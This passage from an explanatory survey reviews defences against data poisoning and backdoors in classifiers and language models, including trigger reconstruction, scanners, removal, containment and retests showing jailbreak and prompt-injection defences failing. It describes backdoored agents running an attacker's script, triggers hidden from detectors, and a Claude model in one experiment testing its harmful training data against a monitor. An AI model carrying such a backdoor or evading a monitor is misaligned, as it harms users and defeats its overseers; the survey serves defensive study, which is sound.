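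Backdoors were harder to stop. Four clean-label backdoors that had worked about 90% of the time or more still worked 13–46% of the time after filtering. Another filter, FLARE, reduced all four to about 10% or less, but the resulting classifiers labelled only 46–55% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% without a filter.

*SAGE* and Kaneko's method for reconstructing a trigger rule both need someone to find the first poisoned examples, and people are bad at this. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and small visual changes. Both methods are therefore better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to discovering an unknown one.

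### Reconstructing a trigger

People who download a model usually can't see its training data, so they have to inspect the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scans to find malicious code in a model's files, but these scans can't find a backdoor in its parameters.

Neural Cleanse, a detector for image classifiers published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label t, it searches for a small patch that makes the classifier answer t on any picture. The search minimises

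(average over clean images x of L(F(x with the patch), t)) + λ × (size of the patch)

where L is the loss function, F is the classifier and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Making a clean classifier read every road sign as a speed limit takes a large patch, because the patch has to hide the real sign. In a backdoored classifier, a patch the size of the attacker's sticker may be enough. Neural Cleanse flags the model if one label needs a much smaller patch than the others do.

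This fails when the trigger is not a small pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose triggers are natural images of an unrelated kind. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training company. The authority supplies the data and knows the training method, so it can train its own clean and backdoored models, fewer than 30 in all, and check which group the company's model resembles. The best version of this test often separated clean models from backdoored ones completely, but someone who downloads a stranger's model has neither the training data nor the training method.

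IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested many detectors in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. But it takes a lot of computation, and methods developed for images often failed on text.

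The programme also found that clean models can have "natural Trojans", weaknesses learned from misleading patterns in ordinary data. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a weakness, so it is worth fixing. But because clean models can have these weaknesses, reconstructing a trigger from a model does not prove that anyone poisoned its data.

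### Finding triggers in language models

Language models make the search much harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a model can produce far more kinds of output than a classifier has labels.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoor triggers. The organisers backdoored five 7-billion-parameter copies of LLaMA-2 so that a secret string would make each model comply with any harmful request. Participants submitted a string for each model, and a separate model scored how harmful the resulting answers were. One of the 12 valid entries contained an exact copy of one planted trigger and a string that differed from another by one punctuation mark. Five entries had little effect on the models' overall behaviour.

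The participants had advantages that a real defender would lack. They knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The two best teams also compared the five models with one another, which a defender with only one suspect model can't do. The models shared a starting point but had different triggers, so the tokens whose internal representations differed most between models were likely to belong to a trigger. The winning team used this to narrow 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models.

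In one model, the winning team also found a string that was more effective than the planted trigger, although the two shared no tokens. Clean models also have strings that make them misbehave, so finding one is weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that does not need to know the trigger or the payload in advance. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data:

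1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned samples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It tests each fragment as a possible trigger. A real one tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also pays unusually little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt.
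4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and they did not hide the triggers from each other or try to defeat the scanner. The last step of the scan used one score designed for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. They planted the backdoors during fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show whether a model would reproduce 250 poisoned documents seen among billions of others in pretraining.

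The scanner often does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near-matches.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries every token as the possible start of a payload and looks for a sequence that the model continues with suspiciously high confidence. ICLScan puts examples of a new, harmless backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it unusually easily. The table shows the share of fixed-output backdoors that each scanner found.

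| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Not finished within 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These results are worse than those in the original papers, which reported almost perfect separation of clean and backdoored models. The Microsoft scanner may also perform worse in an independent retest.

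One partial retest of the scanner has found a weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by a way of talking about a subject, an obsession with a fictional franchise, instead of a fixed string. Of 512 texts that the backdoored model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The retest used short samples and tested only the idea that a model's unprompted output will reveal its trigger, not the full scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, which tried to use a model's internal workings to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

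### Detection by queries

A customer who can only send text to a model has fewer options. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, and feed each answer back to the model as its next input. The text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger.

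The researchers fine-tuned six models with backdoors and tried 20 starting prompts on each. The method exposed the backdoor in five models, but only 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%) led to a detection. Repeating the same prompt led to a detection in one of the 120. The method also produced two false positives, which disappeared when the researchers limited each chain to four steps. The shorter chains still exposed the backdoors in all five models.

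Testing with many prompts can make up for a low detection rate per prompt. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, at least one would succeed 98.6% of the time. But no prompt exposed the backdoor in one model, so the chance depends on the model and more prompts may not help. The payloads were also openly malicious strings, which are much easier for a tester to recognise than a slightly biased answer or a subtle security hole.

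### Reading the parameters

Defenders can look for a backdoor in a model's parameters without having to trigger it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces it left in a fine-tuned model's parameters. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Khilar then evaded the method by keeping some layers fixed during the poisoned training and disguising those layers with noise. The method recovered 0 of 16 triggers, and the backdoors in the eight models disguised this way still worked every time.

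Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made a small model write code that sent web requests to a different server. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). It detected no backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that people often train instead of the whole model.

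Most models on a sharing site are probably clean, so even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% can make most flags false. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, a detector with these rates would flag about nine of them along with about 219 clean ones, so only about one flag in 27 would be real. Such a detector can help decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone is poor evidence against a model's publisher.

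### Removing a backdoor

A developer who finds the poisoned samples can delete them and retrain the model, as Tran and colleagues did. Retraining is affordable for a small image classifier but very expensive for a large language model, which is why many methods are designed to repair the existing model instead.

Pruning switches off the neurons or weights that seem to carry the backdoor. A common variant, fine-pruning, then trains the model on clean data to repair the damage from pruning. Another method, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

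Reese and colleagues measured such methods with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = [(A − A′) ÷ A] × (C′ ÷ C)

Here A and C are the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs before the repair, and A′ and C′ are the same measures after it. Fidelity is useful for ranking methods but may not show what went wrong. A score of 0.9 could mean that the backdoor still works a tenth as often as before, or that the backdoor is gone but the model has lost a tenth of its accuracy.

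The table shows results from one TrojAI test on image classifiers. The two alternatives to pruning use an extra network that compares the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference images. This network either rejects suspicious inputs or corrects the activity.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
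| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The damage to clean models matters because a developer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor would have to treat every model. Correcting the internal activity worked much better than pruning, but the researchers had trained the extra network on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. Correcting the activity also leaves the backdoor in the parameters, so it protects only those who run the extra network alongside the model.

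Language models may be even harder to prune. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models whose creators had built in harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to another language. Some internal features detected the trigger but did not control the response. Turning off certain other features suppressed the language change, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Earlier work on the same models, cited in the paper, found that the triggers use the parts that normally produce the other language, not a separate hidden circuit. Removing those parts could therefore damage the model's ordinary ability to write in that language.

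A defender who knows a trigger can train the model to respond normally to it, but this may not remove the whole backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, so blocking the known trigger is not enough either.

Further clean training without knowledge of the trigger removed some of the backdoors in Price and colleagues' experiments. But in Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the backdoor with an ordinary-text trigger was as strong after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning.

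Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. A repaired model may pass every test with the known trigger and still respond to a variant that nobody has tried. For an important system, replacing the model with one from a trusted source, if one exists, would be safer.

### Containing a backdoored model

Limits on a model's actions work even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor. A sandbox isolates the model's actions from the rest of the computer. Least privilege means giving the model only the files, accounts and network access it needs for the task. The system can also prompt a person to confirm risky commands before running them.

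These measures could stop Hu and colleagues' backdoored agent at several points. If the sandbox allows connections only to approved addresses, the agent can't download the attacker's script. If the script runs anyway, it can read or delete only what the agent's account can reach.

Asking users to confirm commands gives weaker protection than a network rule that always blocks the attacker's server. In the tests of the ordinary-text trigger, the user had asked the agent to set up software or machines, so a real user might well approve the malicious command. The largest agent issued that command on 50.9% of single tries. Even if users caught 90% of the malicious commands, about 5% of encounters with the trigger would still lead to an attack. Over 32 independent encounters, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 81%, compared with zero under the network rule.

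A system can also screen inputs for triggers. ONION, a method from 2021, removes words that make a sentence much less predictable. In tests summarised by Hasan and Hossain, it reduced attack success by more than 40% on average while lowering accuracy by about 1%. It works well against triggers that are rare strings, but it does not stop triggers based on grammar or made of several words placed in different parts of a prompt. An ordinary file path, like the one Hu and colleagues used, would probably also escape detection.

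Containment depends mostly on the payload. The table gives examples from the experiments described so far.

| Payload | What containment can do |
|---|---|
| Running a script from the attacker's server | Block the connection, or limit what the script can reach |
| Writing code that contacts the wrong server | Block the connection during testing, but not after someone deploys the code elsewhere |
| Writing code with a subtle security hole | Little, unless someone reviews the code before using it |
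| Complying with harmful requests | Little in a sandbox, though a separate filter may catch the answer |
| Preferring one company or giving false medical advice | Almost nothing, because the text itself does the harm |

When the payload is plausible text, the user needs an independent way to check it. Alber and colleagues, for example, compared medical answers with a database of established facts, but few subjects have such a database, and it would not help with matters of opinion.

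### Official guidance and its evidence

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers most of these approaches. The backdoor defences it describes include cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, inspecting models and using certified training. The taxonomy reviews published research and reports no new tests, so the strength of its advice depends on the experiments it cites.

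Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test AI systems before using them for critical work. They also recommend "defense in depth", by which they mean combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering at run time, ordinary computer security and continuous monitoring.

This advice rests on stronger evidence than a literature review, because independent teams tested the TrojAI detectors on models that their developers had not seen. But NIST staff were among the evaluators, so the two documents do not draw on entirely separate expertise. The programme also ended before agents became common. Its final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, so its successes with smaller models are weak evidence that detection would work on large ones.

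The tests show that each kind of defence can fail, which is a good reason to use several, but not how much protection the combination provides. If three defences each missed 20% of attacks and their failures were independent, 0.8% of attacks would get past all three. If all three missed the same attacks, 20% would get through. Some overlap is likely, because a backdoor with a natural-looking trigger and a plausible payload can evade a data filter, a scanner and a person reading the output for much the same reason.

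## Why attack demonstrations have outpaced defences

Attack research seems far ahead because so many defences fail once an attacker knows about them. For poisoning, the reason is not that researchers publish fewer defences. Cinà and colleagues classified about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences for image models. Another survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reviews more than 80 papers, of which about 65% cover attacks and 46% cover defences, including 11% that cover both.

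Paper counts for AI security as a whole lean further towards attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 72% focused on attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) looked at 21 surveys, which cited an average of 42 attack papers each. The 19 surveys that cited any defence papers cited an average of 29 of them. In the 15 surveys that allowed a comparison, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers averaged 2.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 5.1. Averaging the ratios overstates the imbalance, though. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another cites half as many, the average ratio is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a surplus of attacks.

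Defence papers may also catch up after a delay. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found very few such defences from before 2020 and a notable rise from 2021. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) found 58 attacks and 61 defences in a newer field, the security of robots and other physical agents controlled by large AI models.

The larger gap is in how well researchers have tested the defences. In Cinà and colleagues' survey, around fifty defences had been tested on backdoors whose trigger is a small patch, but only eleven on triggers that are natural features of a scene. No defence had been tested on the most carefully optimised clean-label attacks that aim to do general damage. Only about a sixth of the defences had been tested on more than one kind of trigger.

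The survey lists only four studies that designed attacks against particular poisoning defences, and together they broke eight defences. All three backdoor studies broke Neural Cleanse, and one also broke Tran and colleagues' spectral filter. The survey therefore can't show how many of the other defences would survive a determined attacker. Three years later, *SoK* still found no common framework for evaluating backdoor defences, and found that published results were often incomplete.

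### What happened when researchers retested defences

The best evidence about weak testing comes from attacks on finished models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested language-model defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes.

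| Retest | Defences re-examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | All 13 gave much less protection than reported |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | All 12 failed, most of them against more than 90% of attacks |

The seven defences that failed in 2018 shared a flaw. Standard attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change to an image, and these defences made the gradient useless without removing the harmful changes. For example, a defence might use a function g to clean up each image x before the classifier f sees it. If g involves a step such as rounding, it has no useful gradient, and a standard attack gets stuck. But g(x) is nearly the same as x, so an attacker can ignore g when calculating the direction of the change:

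gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is imperfect but good enough over many small steps. Of the two defences without this flaw, the better one used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not contradict its claims.

Researchers responded by testing more of their new defences with adaptive attacks, from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the 13 defences in the 2020 retest had already passed some kind of adaptive test, yet all 13 failed. Researchers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, so finding the flaws did not require new technology.

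Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this. Its tool searches through combinations of known techniques, and on 10 of 24 defended models it found clearly stronger attacks than the best standard test did. Automation can therefore expose some weak defences with little effort, but a person may still break a defence that the tool could not.

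Most of the defences in the 2025 retest had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One, which trained the model on examples of known attacks, had reported 2%, but a new automated attack succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant defence, a filter, still let through 71% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while in each case at least one participant succeeded.

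None of these 34 defences was designed to stop poisoning, and attackers who poison training data get much less feedback, so the failure rates don't carry over directly. But the retests show that a researcher's own adaptive test can be too weak, and the same could happen with a poisoning defence.

### One success against every possible attack

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If 50 researchers each try a different attack on a defence, and each attack has an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed.

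This makes a claim of security hard to support, but real systems can still be hard to attack. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers, which check whether a program is posting automatically, whether the account is legitimate, whether it behaves like a normal user's and whether the content breaks the rules. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt.

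Layered defences help less if the layers share a weakness. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several prompt-injection detectors, all of which judged text that the attacker could rewrite. Facebook's layers also use evidence that is harder to fake, such as how an account interacts with other people. This may explain why they seem to work better, although the case study gives no figures for how much spam gets through.

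The argument also depends on how broad the defender's claim is. An attacker can't break a certified defence within its threat model by making more attempts, and a rule that blocks an agent's connections to unknown servers works regardless of what triggers them.

### Choosing the test conditions

Someone who demonstrates an attack can choose the model, the trigger and the measure of success. Cinà and colleagues criticise attacks that assume control of almost the whole training set, and others that are tested on the same images the poison was optimised for. Choices like these made many image attacks look more reliable than they proved to be when Schwarzschild and colleagues retested them. Only 20% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

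Defence researchers can also choose favourable test conditions, and the large number of defences tested only on patch triggers suggests that they do. This weakens a defence paper more than an attack paper. An attack needs to work on only one model with one trigger to prove that such an attack is possible, but a defence that works only against one trigger leaves the model open to an attacker who picks another.

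### The cost of testing

Testing a defence against pretraining poison can take many more training runs than demonstrating an attack. Showing that one attack works from three random starts takes three poisoned runs. Testing a data filter against five attacks in the same way takes 30 runs, half with the filter and half without. Researchers also need runs on clean data to measure how much the filter harms the model.

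The computation these runs need grows quickly with model size. Training a language model takes computation roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so one run of the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments took about 470 times as much as one run of the smallest. Small models may be a good guide to how many poisoned documents an attack needs, since the number hardly changed with size in those experiments. It is less clear whether they are as good a guide to how well a filter or detector works.

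The attacks that would test a defence best often take the most computation to run. Cinà and colleagues describe attacks that optimise the poisoned samples while accounting for how the model will learn from them. Solving this problem directly takes computing time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs a thousand times as much. Approximations such as gradient matching need less computation, and a patch trigger needs even less. This may be one reason why far more defences have been tested on patches than on optimised poison.

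Cost only partly explains the gap between attacks and defences, because some attack research, such as Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, is also expensive. In addition, many defences work on a finished model without retraining it, although an adaptive attack on them usually requires retraining.

### Who pays for a defence

A defence can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that would have to pay for it. Suppose that a company expects to save money by using a defence only if

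cost of the defence < p × r × H × s

where p is the yearly chance of an attack, r is the share of attacks that the defence stops, H is the total harm from an attack and s is the share of that harm that falls on the company. If p is 1%, r is one half and H is $100 million, the defence prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year. If only a tenth of the harm falls on the company, its own saving is $50,000, and it has no financial reason to spend $200,000 on the defence. The cost can also take the form of lower accuracy, as with certified voting on ImageNet.

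This is a general economic argument, and weak defences do not prove that it applies to AI companies. The companies may instead consider the attacks unlikely. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common.

Research papers rarely help companies make this decision. More than a quarter of the 88 papers did not mention economics. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' slides for a 2023 conference, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the time people spent. Anderson (2021) noted in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years, yet almost 90% of organisations in a survey said they were not equipped to protect their models.

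Academic career incentives may add to the problem. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* argues that attack papers more easily count as new, because every new model or product gives researchers something else to attack. This could explain why AI security in general has more attack papers than defence papers, but not why poisoning defences are weak, since there are many of them. The demand for novelty may also hurt defences by rewarding researchers for proposing new ones instead of retesting existing ones.

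### Who moves second

In attacks on a finished model, the developer usually releases the model with its protections first, and the attacker then studies them and adapts. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning reverses this order, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

The reversal gives a developer two advantages. An attacker who posts text on the web can't easily change copies that a crawler has already stored, while the developer can search those copies years later with a better filter. The attacker also gets little feedback, whereas the Claude model in Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment tested its harmful training data against a monitor.

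A developer's check for poisoned data helps only if the attacker did not anticipate it. Filters and detectors are often public, so an attacker can design poison to pass them before posting it. Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker who placed poisoned points close together so that they would not look like outliers. An attacker can also post several versions in the hope that one gets through.

Being able to inspect the data helps the developer only if they have kept it and have some idea what to look for. After the model is released, the attacker can choose when and where to use the trigger, and can try variants if the first attempt fails. If the model's parameters are public, the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

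The order also depends on the type of attack. An attacker who plants documents for a chatbot to look up can see the chatbot's answers, change the documents and try again, and so can keep adapting to the defence. Souly and colleagues' argument applies best to pretraining.

### Whether research attacks resemble real ones

Another criticism, from Apruzzese and colleagues, is that defences against the attacks researchers study may not be what companies need. In August 2022, their searches of the AI Incident Database returned only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate real companies to steal passwords. In one month, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to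 fool it.

The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages and blurred its logo on 23. On others, they cropped the logo or left it out. None of this requires gradients or any knowledge of machine learning.

The sample probably misses the most successful attacks, though, because it contained only pages that left the detector unsure. An ideal adversarial example would make the detector confident that a fake page was genuine. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell from a page how its creator made it. In their 2023 slides, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

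The number of queries or poisoned samples an attack uses can be a misleading measure of the effort it takes. In a contest to evade seven phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608. But the winning team had two people and submitted its last attempt after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12. A criminal would probably prefer the solo entrant's approach. A count of poisoned samples also leaves out the work of designing them and getting them into a dataset.

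Later work makes the same criticism about particular uses. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect intruders on computer networks, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it. It concludes that most defences against such attacks have large downsides and little benefit. It takes its claim that real cases are lacking from earlier work by Apruzzese, so that claim is not independent evidence that such attacks are rare. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues found that most of the poisoning attacks they examined needed far more access to training data than practitioners said outsiders had.

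The criticism applies only partly to few-sample attacks. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained random tokens, and Hu and colleagues' contained ordinary prose, so neither attack needed gradients or knowledge of the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues consider attacks that control only a small share of the data more realistic. Bagchi's experiment with AI agents that planted backdoors suggests that the expertise needed may also be falling.

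The economic part of the criticism is harder to answer because phishing and malicious files are usually quicker. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants something these methods can't provide, such as lasting influence on what a model tells millions of users.

Apruzzese and colleagues object that worst-case research concentrates on a few kinds of model and attack, so its results are a poor guide to which defences a company should buy first. They accept that the individual papers are sound and that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future.

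### Whether publishing attacks helps defenders

Souly and colleagues accept that publishing their results could encourage people to try poisoning. They consider the risk small because they studied attacks that were already in the literature, had not shown that a backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and did not release their code or data. They also argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders act after attackers do.

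Nasr and colleagues make the stronger claim that keeping retests secret would be more dangerous than publishing them, because companies would go on using defences that only appear to work. This argument is persuasive when a defence is already in use and its users would stop relying on it if they learned it had failed. It is weaker for a new attack that no one knows how to stop, since attackers can use the information immediately and defenders can't.

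Both arguments come from researchers who publish attacks and benefit from doing so, and neither paper measures what happened after publication. Carlini and colleagues' work provides some evidence that disclosure leads to repairs, since AI companies changed their interfaces and some image datasets added hashes after warnings. But some later datasets still lacked hashes. Where companies responded to a private warning, publication may not have been necessary for the repair, though it did tell other developers about the problem.

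How much detail to publish is a separate decision. A general description is enough to warn developers, and Souly and colleagues published only that. Other researchers need more detail to check a result or test a new defence against the same attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore released their code, as did Tramèr and colleagues, who first contacted the creators of all 13 defences. Apruzzese and colleagues favour releasing code because it exposes mistakes. They cite a well-known evaluation of attacks and defences whose flaws were found partly because its code was public. About half of the papers they reviewed came with public code.

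Researchers have more reason to withhold code that produces ready-to-use poisoned data than code that tests a defence against poisoning. A filter's designer could share the test code with other researchers on request, which would slow outside checks but also make misuse harder.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test of a defence needs a precise threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers used "white-box" and "black-box" for quite different levels of attacker knowledge, so two defences tested under the same term may have faced very different attackers. A poisoning test should specify how many samples the attacker can add, whether they can choose the labels, and what they know about the filter, the model and later training.

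Researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to defeat it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, says that resisting attacks designed for other defences is necessary but not sufficient. It advises researchers to work out why an existing attack fails and change the attack accordingly. For a poisoning defence, this could mean trying new triggers, payloads and ways of writing the samples, with a new training run for each serious attempt.

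Researchers also need to check that the attack works. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an adversarial-example attack is faulty, such as failing even when there is no limit on how much it can change the image. A similar check for poisoning would be to keep raising the number of poisoned samples. If the attack fails even when most of the training data is poisoned, it is probably faulty, and its failure at 250 samples is weak evidence for the defence.

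In tests of a defence, the attacker and defender should act in the same order as in a real attack. For pretraining poison, an outside team could study the defence and submit poisoned samples. The defender would then filter the data, train the model and inspect it without knowing the trigger or payload, and the outside team would get a limited number of attempts to activate the backdoor. For attacks that plant documents for a chatbot to look up, the attackers should be able to see the chatbot's answers and revise the documents.

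The results should include the attack success rate, the defence's effect on accuracy for clean inputs, its false alarms and computing time, and the hours that people on both sides spent. Nasr and colleagues also recommend testing with human attackers, and warn that AI models used to judge whether an attack succeeded can be fooled.

If an attack fails in all 100 independent trials, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below about 3%, but a different attack might succeed every time. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A defence that several independent teams have tried hard to break deserves more trust than one that only its designers have tested.

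A defence can be useful without passing the hardest version of this test. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue for also studying defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since these attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, although they broke every detector they tried. A developer can reasonably use such a defence against common attacks, as long as its designers do not claim that it stops an attacker who has studied it.
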